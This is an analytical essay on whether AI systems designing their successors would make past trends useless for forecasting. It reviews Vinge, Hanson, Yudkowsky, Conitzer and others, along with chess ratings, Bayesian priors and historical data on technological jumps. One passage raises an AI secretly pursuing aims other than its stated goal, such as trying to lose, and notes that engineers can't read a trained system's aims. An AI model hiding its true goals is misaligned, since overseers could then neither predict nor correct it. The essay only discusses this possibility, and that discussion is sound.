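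AI certainly helps improve AI to some degree, but not fully autonomously, at least at Anthropic, where Claude did not work alone on any of the research the company measured. Self-sustaining acceleration probably hasn't begun either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd similarly judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress a great deal.

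The steady rise of Epoch's index since 2024 fits this reading. Over the past few years, staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown more than threefold a year. If AI were already making research accelerate unaided, the extra staff and computing power should have made progress visibly speed up further. Instead, they have kept the pace of progress roughly constant, much as extra researchers did for Moore's law. The comparison is only rough, because the index might not show a recent change, and a loop that had just passed the threshold would look almost the same.

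Outsiders can't check much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that existing evidence is too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research and comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release. METR says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Forecasts vary widely, partly because they are about different events. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power, which reflects both more computers and better methods, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) gave an 8 per cent chance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build the next one by itself. Clark and the study's forecasters could both be right, because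 AI could take over the design work even as each improvement became harder than the last.

For now, the loop exists only in part. Machines do much of the work of building the next machines, while people supervise it. Design has replaced natural selection, but the tipping-point argument is weaker than it would be if machines designed their successors on their own. Forecasters can still use the recent record of engineering, as long as they remember that people were directing the research during that period.

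## Whether humans could understand what comes after them

The history of engineering is useful to forecasters partly because people made the choices in it, and other people can work out why. If machines made the choices, humans might not be able to follow them. Writers on AI often express this worry by comparing the future gap between machines and humans to the gap between humans and ants, goldfish or chimpanzees. If the analogy holds for understanding as well as for power, the tipping-point argument becomes much stronger, because humans could not adjust old forecasts to new conditions they were unable to describe.

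### Vinge's wall

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future." They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future. He attributed this partly to the speed of machines, but he also expected the most advanced minds to exchange thoughts at far higher rates than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. He doubted that human ideas of good and evil would still apply, because they depend on minds being separate and staying much the same.

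*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) collected comments from scientists and writers, many of whom objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a human-level mind could understand higher levels in a general way, if slowly. He still believed the strong claim by intuition, but the claim he called very credible was the milder one that progress in a superhuman world would be less knowable than progress in the past.

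Vinge had even come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast number of lesser processes supplied it with information. He also said that his idea left the form of the post-human world entirely open. In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list where the debate continued, the organiser gave up, saying he had wrongly assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to discuss.

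The mild claim is probably true, but it gives little support to the tipping-point argument. A farmer in 1600 would have found the year 2000 harder to foresee than 1700, but many of his expectations would still have been right, such as that people would eat, trade and fight wars.

### What Gloor's scale leaves out

Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* places chimpanzees at 350, average humans at 500 and Einstein at 750 on an intelligence scale with no upper end. The scale makes it look natural to compare the gap between machines and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. A machine 150 points above average humans might seem bound to baffle them as they baffle chimpanzees, who are 150 points below them.

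But that machine would be at 650, well below Einstein. Einstein is 250 points above the average person, a larger gap than the one between the average person and a chimpanzee. Yet physics students learn relativity every year, even though they couldn't have discovered it. So distance on this scale is a poor measure of whether one mind can understand another's ideas.

In a footnote, Gloor gives another version of the scale, with chimpanzees at 200, the average human at 245 and Einstein at 253. This version puts more weight on inborn learning ability than the main scale, which emphasizes what people achieve after a lifetime of learning and using tools. It fits the analogy better, since a chimpanzee could never learn relativity, however much it was taught. But both sets of numbers are made up, and the lack of an upper limit doesn't show whether anything above humans would be beyond explanation.

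### Ants that give humans orders

Conitzer wants to show that a much weaker mind couldn't even make the right request. He can't give direct examples, because a human author can't describe an option that no human could think of. So he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs in the humans' voices, each set under a different arrangement.

| What the ants have humans do | What happens |
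|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters | Humans never study disease, and colonies die without anyone knowing why |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Humans farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study in their free time, but act as before | Humans identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it |
| Give information only | Humans can point out food and predators, but can't explain infection |
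| Take only actions that ants recognise | Humans lead infected ants away, but may not make an antifungal |
| Do anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged | Humans fill the galaxy to protect ants that can never leave Earth |
| Do what ants would want if they understood | A council of humans guesses, and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

Most of these arrangements fail because they restrict humans to what ants can grasp, which rules out nearly everything that would have helped. The anteater farms fail because humans are unrestricted and produce a result that the ants couldn't have foreseen or understood afterwards. Conitzer sets aside whether such orders would be technically possible, and readily admits that the analogy fails in places, since ants didn't create humans.

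A more important difference is that language would let humans start with a far better request than any ant could make. Ants have no word for disease, but people can ask for protection against diseases that nobody has discovered, much as a patient asks a doctor to treat whatever is wrong with her.

General requests don't solve the problem in the last row of the table, though. Somebody has to decide what people would want from options they can't conceive of, and those people couldn't check the decision, whereas the patient can at least tell whether the pain has gone. The ants have the same difficulty, since they can't name what they could most use. Vinge touched on this in 1998, when he recalled suggesting that a superhuman world might achieve any goal that humans could state and objectively measure. He accepted that some clear goals would remain out of reach, but asked what humans would do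 once the others were met.

Conitzer also considers the objections that machines might not get much further than people, and that people could keep up through language, culture and some help from AI. He finds the second more plausible but doubts that anyone can be confident of it. His evidence is quantum physics, which people still don't understand intuitively a century after first developing it. But people seem able to do science that they can't grasp intuitively, since quantum theory makes extremely accurate predictions and engineers use it to design lasers and computer chips.

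### Steps that happen only once

Vinding argues that the gap between chimpanzees and humans came from two things that had not existed before, symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas humans can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, and a cleverer mind could only improve the accuracy. Biologists can likewise discover evolution by natural selection only once.

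Vinge compares humans trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replies that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because people are too far above them in intelligence. Humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so they should be able to understand much about minds more capable than their own.

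Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, applies this to the largest mind he can imagine, a computer built around a whole star. Physics limits how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime. If there were several such computers, the speed of light would delay their messages. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a reply from there would take at least about eight and a half years, however intelligent the computers were. Naam also expects competition inside these computers because their resources would be finite, and game theory and evolutionary theory could partly describe that competition.

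These limits are real, but they leave a great deal open, including what goals a designed intelligence would pursue.

Vinding's claim that the steps can't be repeated is also weaker than it sounds. Humans can't invent language for the first time again, but they may entirely lack some other ability. Their failure to name such an ability is little evidence that none exists, since chimpanzees presumably don't notice that they lack physics.

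He argues more convincingly that the steps were largely cultural, so a baby from 30,000 years ago who grew up today could perhaps become an engineer, while a baby chimpanzee could not. The analogy with chimpanzees therefore assumes that teaching wouldn't close the gap between humans and machines. If teaching would close it, Stone Age adults are a better comparison, since they would find the modern world bewildering but could learn to understand much of it.

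### Whether human minds are general enough

The theory of computation gives one reason to expect that teaching would work. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a powerful one can, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the same steps by hand. Hanson (1998), replying to Damien Sullivan in *Incomprehensible Minds*, agreed that it is incoherent to build a mind out of ordinary computation and then suppose that it does something beyond computation. He wrote that humans may be slow and forgetful, but enough of them with enough time could understand just about anything important. The physicist David Deutsch similarly calls humans "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain.

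"Enough time" can be very long. Suppose a machine performs a billion billion operations a second, and a person works through them by hand at one a second without sleeping. One second of the machine's work would take her about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A billion people who divided the work perfectly would need 32 years.

Humans might also carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. A clerk can follow instructions for multiplying large numbers without knowing what the numbers are for. Understanding usually involves finding a shorter description, such as seeing that a million steps amount to sorting a list. The theory of computation guarantees that humans can carry out the steps, but not that there is a description short enough for a human to grasp. Deutsch's and Hanson's claims both depend on the further assumption that there is one. Hanson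 admits that the apparent generality of human language and computation has "seduced" him.

Kevin Kelly writes on his blog, The Technium, that humans don't have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. His view doesn't fit either side well. If human minds are specialised, some things may well be beyond them. But a machine might be just as specialised in a different way, and each could fail to understand the other.

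### Two arguments from natural selection

Every other species has limits to what it can understand, and so perhaps do humans. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, turns this into a calculation that he calls "admittedly crude." Among the billions of species that have lived on Earth, every one except humans clearly lacked the ability to understand physical reality fully. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next one has it is

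(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

But the same calculation would show that humans can't do calculus, since no other species can. The rule works only if nothing sets the new case apart from the old ones, and Wolpert himself stresses how far science and mathematics have set humans apart by letting them transform the planet. The conclusion may still be right, but counting species gives it almost no support.

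Wolpert has a better argument. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection should have given humans little more mental ability than they needed to survive on the African savanna. If fully understanding nature requires an ability that was neither useful there nor a by-product of one that was, humans probably lack it. He mentions that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Paper and computers help with storage, but they don't let anyone see a thousand connected items at a glance, which some theories may require.

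The exception for by-products matters a great deal, however. Quantum physics was no use on the savanna, so the ability to do it must be a by-product of something else. Nobody knows how much people can understand through such by-products. Wolpert's argument makes a limit on human understanding likely, but it can't show where the limit is or whether the machines people build will soon exceed it.

James Miles (2024) uses natural selection to reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, an essay in Philosophy Now. He thinks there are two ceilings on evolved intelligence. Most animals stay below the lower one because cleverer animals are better at cheating, which breaks up their groups. Humans got past it through language, which he thinks happens to about one species in a billion. But once culture rather than genes held large groups together, he argues, selection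 stopped favouring greater intelligence. He concludes that any aliens would also have stopped at about this level, with an average IQ of around 100.

The claim about selection is doubtful. People with culture still differ in how many children they have, and some of that difference could depend on intelligence. Even if selection did stop, it needn't have stopped at the same level of intelligence in aliens, because the level required for language might vary between planets.

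More importantly, Miles's ceiling applies only to minds that evolve naturally. An engineer who wants a cleverer machine doesn't need natural selection to favour one. If anything, Miles's argument supports Vinge's. If humans stopped improving as soon as they were clever enough for civilisation, they are probably far less intelligent than it is possible to be. Gloor quotes Bostrom making a similar point, that humans may be the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation.

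### What chess can show

Vinding also has numerical evidence. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Vinding puts an early beginner at about 300, Magnus Carlsen's record at 2882 and the best possible player at about 3600. With a gap of 700 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1.7 per cent, or three or four draws in a hundred games and no wins. (Vinding says around 1.5 per cent. The exact gap between his figures is 718 points, which gives 1.6.)

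A beginner is rated 2,582 points below Carlsen and should score one point in nearly three million games. On Vinding's figures, the best human is much closer to perfect play than a beginner is to the best human. He adds that computers took more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997. If human abilities lay close together, as some intelligence scales imply, computers should have gone from novice to champion level quickly.

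This is good evidence that people differ widely in chess skill. But most of the difference between a beginner and Carlsen comes from practice, and probably talent, at one game, so we can infer little from it about the learning ability that humans share and chimpanzees lack.

The comparison with perfect play also has a technical problem, because Elo ratings measure only differences within a pool of players who meet one another. Adding 500 points to every chess program's rating wouldn't change the predictions for games between programs. Human ratings come from games between humans, and program ratings largely from games between programs, so subtracting 2882 from 3600 means little unless enough games connect the two pools. For the same reason, a program rated above 3600 on a list of programs wouldn't by itself refute Vinding's estimate. The formula is also least reliable for huge rating gaps,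 since nobody will play three million games to check it.

A more basic problem is that the rules of chess set the ceiling. Even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake, so when both sides rarely make one, most games are draws. That is probably why AlphaZero and Stockfish drew so many of their games. Noughts and crosses has an even lower ceiling. A careful child can play it as well as any machine ever will, but that doesn't show that children are near the limits of intelligence. Science, business and war have no known ceiling of this kind, so a small gap at the top of chess is weak evidence of a small gap elsewhere.

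### Knowing the principles and predicting the moves

Understanding how a system chooses its actions is different from being able to predict them. A programmer can know exactly how a chess program searches for moves and still be unable to predict its next move. If she could predict every move in time, she could play those moves herself and be as strong as the program. So nobody can predict all of a better player's moves during a game, however well they understand how it chooses them.

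Vinge has a strong argument about specific discoveries and plans. If machines become much better than people at science or strategy, people won't be able to predict which ones the machines will come up with, even by extrapolating old trends or using game theory. Vinding, Hanson and Naam make a strong case that general principles will still apply. A mind that nobody can predict in detail still needs energy, can't send messages faster than light, and may have to compete with others.

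Neither kind of understanding guarantees the other, which is why the argument so often makes no progress. One side points out that nobody foresaw a brilliant move, and the other replies that the move obeyed the rules. The animal analogies add to the confusion, because ants and goldfish lack both kinds of understanding and so seem to show that the two go together. But Finney (1998), a participant in the debate about Vinge's essay, thought that humans might be like ants to superhuman minds and still predict some of their behaviour correctly, as ants do with humans.

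Besides understanding general principles, the programmer can predict that the chess program will beat her, even though she can't predict its moves, because she knows that it is trying to win. If it were secretly trying to lose, or to make a pretty pattern with the pawns, her prediction of the result would be worthless too. Predictions about machines much cleverer than people would likewise depend on knowing what the machines were trying to achieve. This is hard to know, because engineers can't simply read a trained system's aims from the billions of numbers inside it. Choosing good aims is also hard, as it was for Conitzer's ants when they chose aims for their humans.

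## What the past can say about an event without precedent

The last step of the tipping-point argument infers "the past is no guide" from "this has never happened before". The step is invalid as it stands, because every event is new in some respect. An engineer building the first bridge over a river still relies on what people have learned about steel. The argument needs a reason to think that the change from human to machine designers matters to the forecast in a way that a new river usually doesn't.

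### Forecasters before humans and before life

Yudkowsky's parable *Surprised by Brains* tries to supply this reason by showing how a sensible observer who had seen only animals would have reached reasonable but wrong conclusions about brains. When the Believer predicts that brains will outdo natural selection, the Skeptic takes him to mean that they might be 50 per cent faster, and calculates that they would then take the lead in another eight billion years, by which time the Sun will have swollen up. He asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. He also argues that chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genome with the early humans, should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas.

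The parable comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In another chapter, Yudkowsky discusses the origin of life. Before then, he writes, no search in the universe built on earlier results, since a star that burned unusually long did nothing to improve the next star. He supposes that the first molecule able to copy itself had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies. He thinks the copying errors mattered far more than the increase in number, because some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves. He says that extrapolating earlier trends could not have revealed what was coming.

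Both stories describe the one moment when trusting the trend was a mistake. Suppose someone had predicted, at the start of every million years since the first nervous systems, that no animal would build a civilisation in the next million. Of about 600 predictions, only the last would have been wrong. That failure mattered more than all the successes, but expecting a break in the trend every time would not have helped, since that forecast would have been wrong every time except the last. A forecaster therefore needs some sign that the present case is the exception.

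### Two hypotheses with the same history

Past data can't provide that sign if every hypothesis predicts the same data. Let hypothesis A be that machine ability will stay on its present trend, whoever does the designing. Hypothesis B is that it will stay on the same trend until machines design machines, and then rise much faster. Someone starts out by giving B a probability of 10 per cent and A the other 90. The record so far, *H*, comes entirely from the time when people led the design, so A and B make it equally likely. Call that likelihood 0.3. By Bayes' theorem,

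P(B given *H*) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1

B started at 10 per cent and is still at 10 per cent. The 0.3 cancels out, as any other number would, so another twenty years of steady progress under human designers would also leave B at 10 per cent.

This is a success for the tipping-point argument, because nobody can refute B by pointing out how long the trend has lasted. But the record doesn't support B either. Someone who began by giving B a probability of 1 per cent should still give it 1 per cent, and the calculation doesn't show whose starting probability was right.

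The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the general point with an invented colour, "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". People dismiss grue because they know of no reason why a date should affect emeralds. B is easier to defend, since a change of designer could plausibly affect the speed of design. But its defenders need evidence to justify a particular prior, either about how design works or about how often comparable changes have broken comparable trends.

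A and B may also make different predictions about the period before machines take over completely. If the handover is gradual, B predicts some acceleration while machines are doing part of the work. An observation three times as likely under B as under A would change the odds of B from 1:9 to 3:9, raising its probability from 10 per cent to 25. The signs that a loop has begun are evidence of this kind, but it's hard to say whether they are three times as likely under B or only slightly more likely.

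### Choosing the past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters compare with a new one. Hanson's reference class for AI is the great speed-ups in growth, including those that came with farming and industry. He accepts that creating designed minds will differ in its details from everything before it, but thinks earlier events are still informative.

Hanson's example in the debate is a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, a person needs its length, the weight of its head and how much it bends. To see that it is dangerous to hold up in a thunderstorm, she needs to know only that it is long and conducts electricity. If she wants to hang it on a wall, its texture and colour matter, and a mask with similar colours is a good comparison, though it would be useless for estimating what the hammer costs to carry. So whether two things are comparable depends on the question.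 Hanson's question is about growth in a system whose capacity depends mainly on what it knows, and he points out that thousands of economists have spent decades testing ideas about such systems.

He distrusts concepts that nobody can test in this way. His advice, according to MinibearRex's summary of *Test Near, Apply Far* (2012), is to avoid new abstractions that deal only with distant things and to use ones that have already worked on nearer things. *Vet Abstractions*, on his blog, suggests trying abstractions on examples and checking whether related ones give consistent answers, but adds that there is no general method.

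This is good advice, and it would rule out a lot of careless talk about superintelligence. But economists have tested their ideas only on economies that people run, so the ideas could pass every available test and still fail in an economy that machines run. The Skeptic in the parable also used only concepts that had worked on everything he had seen.

In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky replies that Hanson assumes his conclusion. He writes that using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis ..." Yudkowsky would compare self-improving AI only with the dawn of life, and only to convey its scale, because he doesn't think anyone can extrapolate from that comparison either.

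Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson asks why Engelbart's team didn't race ahead, if using tools to build better tools lets a small group do that. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thinks that tools need thousands of small insights from many builders and users, as well as a few big ones, so one team can't get far ahead alone. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", presumably because a mouse doesn't improve its user's brain.

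| Past cases | What they suggest about machines that design machines |
|---|---|
| Farming and industry | Much faster growth, with the gains spread among many groups |
| Engelbart's team | Useful tools, but no great lead for their inventors |
| The first replicator, the first humans | A break that leaves everything else behind |

Each row is a fair inference from its own cases, so most of the disagreement is about which cases to use. *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue about forecasting from similar past cases, proposes that such forecasts get weaker as the cases become less alike. If many people sleep for eight hours, the next person probably will too, but a cat may not. One character objects that every manager of a software project will then claim that his project differs from all others as a cat differs from a human. The other replies that such managers are fools. No doubt many are,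 but calling them fools doesn't help anyone tell a foolish claim to be an exception from a justified one, and people who build AI are also tempted to make such claims.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes evidence that might change his mind. He would like to see examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and he would take notice of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He believes that culture and language came from several modest improvements to the brain. Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain supports this view, though neuron counts give little information about how the neurons connect.

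### Whether the argument undermines itself

People who accept the tipping-point argument often cite the rise of humans, which is itself part of history. If history is no guide to designed intelligence, it seems that the rise of humans is no guide either, and the argument loses its best reason to expect a break with the past.

Defenders of the argument usually reply that they use the past to learn how things work, not to extend trends. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with Socrates, who died after drinking hemlock. Someone could predict his death because other people have died that way. A chemist who had never heard of anyone drinking hemlock could also predict it if she knew that hemlock contains coniine and how coniine disrupts the junctions between nerves and muscles. Similarly, the first living thing was unlike anything before it, but its atoms behaved as atoms always had.

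This reply works, but it changes the conclusion. The chemist relies on the past as much as anyone, since she learned about coniine from earlier observations of organic molecules. So the claim that the past is no guide has to be replaced with a weaker one, that an old curve is a bad guide once the process behind it changes, and that knowledge of how selection and design work is a better guide.

The Bayesian example can include this. Let M be the theory that trends break upwards when a new kind of designer takes over. Suppose that M has a 20 per cent chance of being true, and that B has a 40 per cent chance if M is true and 2.5 per cent if it isn't. B's overall probability is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 10 per cent, as before. If the rise of humans was four times as likely if M is true as if it isn't, that evidence raises the probability of M from 20 to 50 per cent, and of B from 10 to about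 21 per cent. So an older break in the record can support B even though the smooth recent trend can't.

These inputs are invented, and they determine the result. The ratio of four is especially doubtful, because people devised theories like M partly to explain the rise of humans, so that rise can't test M as a new case would. Growth also sped up with farming and industry, though the designers were human before and after, so trends can break without a new designer.

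Knowledge of a mechanism also has to be good enough to give an answer. Chemists have that kind of knowledge about what coniine does to nerves. In the debate, Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to take off if it is above a threshold and stay flat if it is not, but he gives no value for the threshold. He also writes that if he had watched the first replicator, he might have expected it to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop, so someone who understood the mechanism could easily have missed the largest break with the past.

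### How often technologies jump

We can also estimate a prior by counting how often technological trends have broken. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers looked for developments that seemed discontinuous, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. They then found historical data for each one and measured any jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

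The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of them of more than a hundred. Many were in trends so noisy or short that the jump meant little. Only 14 of the jumps of more than a hundred years were robust, meaning that they clearly departed from the earlier trend, and ten events caused all 14.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
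| SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
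| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts treats its rates as a loose upper bound because the researchers had searched for jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate look at 50 technologies, 12 of which had a "big" discontinuity. Its author assumes that closer study would confirm a third of these, which makes 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. A commenter finds this reasonable but thinks it may be too high.

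The answer also depends on the period. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives an average of about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, or roughly 2.5 per cent over 25 years. A forecaster could therefore use these studies to support a prior for B anywhere from 2.5 to 32 per cent, so the 10 per cent in the example is at least not absurd. But none of the figures fits B very well, because people designed the pyramid, the ship and the missile. The counts measure how often human engineering produces surprises and give no evidence about what happens when the designer changes.

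The size of a jump can depend on the curve researchers measure it against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that one. Ships did not go on to follow the steeper curve, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

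A jump may also be a sign that faster progress will follow. Grace notes that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply at some point, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The fast period can be short, though. After about a century of record-breaking pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

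The missile is the most instructive case, because a forecaster could have seen it coming. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, while the earlier record for a military payload, set by an aeroplane in 1945, was 288 knots. Rockets were improving faster than planes, but they didn't count towards the transatlantic record until they had the range, so the first one that did was bound to break the record by a huge margin. Earlier Atlantic crossings were no guide to the jump in 1957, but Grace points out that anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted it. By analogy, someone who wants to know whether machine designers will break the trend should measure how well machines design, even while people still do most of the design work.

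### Vinding's warning about trends

Vinding worries that the comparison with chimpanzees has an "insidious influence", making people feel they can't trust current theories and trends because humans turned out so different from chimpanzees. He would rather rely on the best available theories and a close study of the past. He thinks what economists know about growth makes a sudden takeoff by a single AI system unlikely.

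He gives no evidence that the comparison affects people in this way, but it plausibly does, and the inference would be bad. The gap between two species is no reason to doubt a forecast of next year's electricity demand. It matters only for trends that depend on who does the thinking, and only if that is about to change. The pace of AI research may well be one, but most trends that people use are not.

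The growth record that Vinding trusts has the same limit as *H* in the example, because people ran the economies it covers. He also wants people to study how human abilities developed, which he describes as a gradual process of culture over thousands of years. That process was gradual compared with a human life but extremely abrupt compared with animal evolution, so the history he recommends studying includes a case in which an old trend failed.

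His warning applies equally to people who are confident of an intelligence explosion. Vinge predicted when superhuman machines would arrive by extending a hardware trend, and someone who distrusted trends would have to give up that forecast too.
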